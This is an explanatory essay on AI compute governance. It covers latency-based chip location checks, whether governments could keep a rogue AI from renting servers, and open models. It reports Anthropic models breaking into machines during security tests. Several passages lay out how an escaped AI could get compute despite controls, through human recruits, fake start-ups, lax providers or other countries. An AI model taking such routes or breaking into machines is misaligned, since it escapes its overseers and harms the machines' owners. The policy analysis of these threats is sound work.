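Someone can move a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer, so some researchers want to use the chip itself to verify its location. Al Ramiah and colleagues include location checks after the sale among their proposed controls. In one common design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers away.

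A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may just be congested. A smuggler might also disconnect the chip or extract its key. But a chip that stopped replying would at least give the seller a reason to investigate, and nobody could pass the check with a dummy server.

In December 2026 these checks were still mostly proposals. The November rule relies on customer records and monthly reports instead. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to move advanced American chips through its territory, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

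Location checks would do little against a rogue AI that rents a server. The chip would be where its owner said it was, and the check would not reveal who was using it.

### Could governments close rental to a rogue AI?

In the 2024 debate over escaped AI copies, some researchers accepted that governments might not be able to stop a rogue AI from making money through crime, but thought governments could fairly easily stop it from spending that money on computing power. They also argued that if the world could agree to slow down AI development, it could agree to cut off rogue agents.

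Others thought this underestimated how many small suppliers there are. One participant had just rented three eight-chip servers without any identity check. A rogue AI could also recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, set up a fake start-up to order servers, or pay a hosting company that asks few questions. If most countries tightened their rules, it could look for one that had not. METR had doubts that year about shutting down scattered copies, for similar reasons.

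*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the second group on two points. A customer refused by one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries, and customer checks do not cover privately owned machines. Providers could share their records to detect this splitting, but they compete with each other and would need a legal way to share them.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different amounts of hardware. Suppose there are 200 independent providers and each has a 2% chance of accepting a customer without a proper check. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, so a rogue AI that needs one server will almost certainly get it. But on average only four of the 200 will accept. If each has 20 servers to spare, the AI gets 80, which is enough to run 80 copies of the trillion-parameter model but far too few to compete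 with a leading AI company. Even the researchers who thought it would be hard to stop rogue AIs from renting hardware did not expect rogue copies to catch up with such companies.

Customer checks are worth having if the danger grows with the number of copies of an AI, but much less so if a few copies could do serious harm. They could also make the copies easier to trace afterward, because investigators could look for the false name or human helper the AI had to use.

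### Machines that need no willing broker

A rogue AI may not need to rent computing power. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it, and the developer can no longer refuse to run it or cut off a dangerous user. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that efficient open models have made controls on cloud providers partly obsolete, because people can run them on many other machines. The argument is stronger for small models than for the largest, which still need expensive servers. An open model also does nothing until a person or another AI starts it.

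An AI agent can also break into a machine instead of asking to use it. Anthropic's models did this during security tests that the company reviewed in a September 2026 account. Penalties for helping an AI could not have prevented these break-ins, because the machines' owners had not agreed to help. The incidents do not show that a model could have moved itself onto such a machine and kept running there, which is harder than breaking in.

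Most computers are too small to be much use for that. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 3% of the trillion-parameter model, so an agent would need more than 30 laptops passing data to each other over slow home connections. It would do better to break into a server built for AI. A laboratory that has paid $281,000 for its only server would probably notice a stranger using it, but a cloud company with tens of thousands of servers might take longer.
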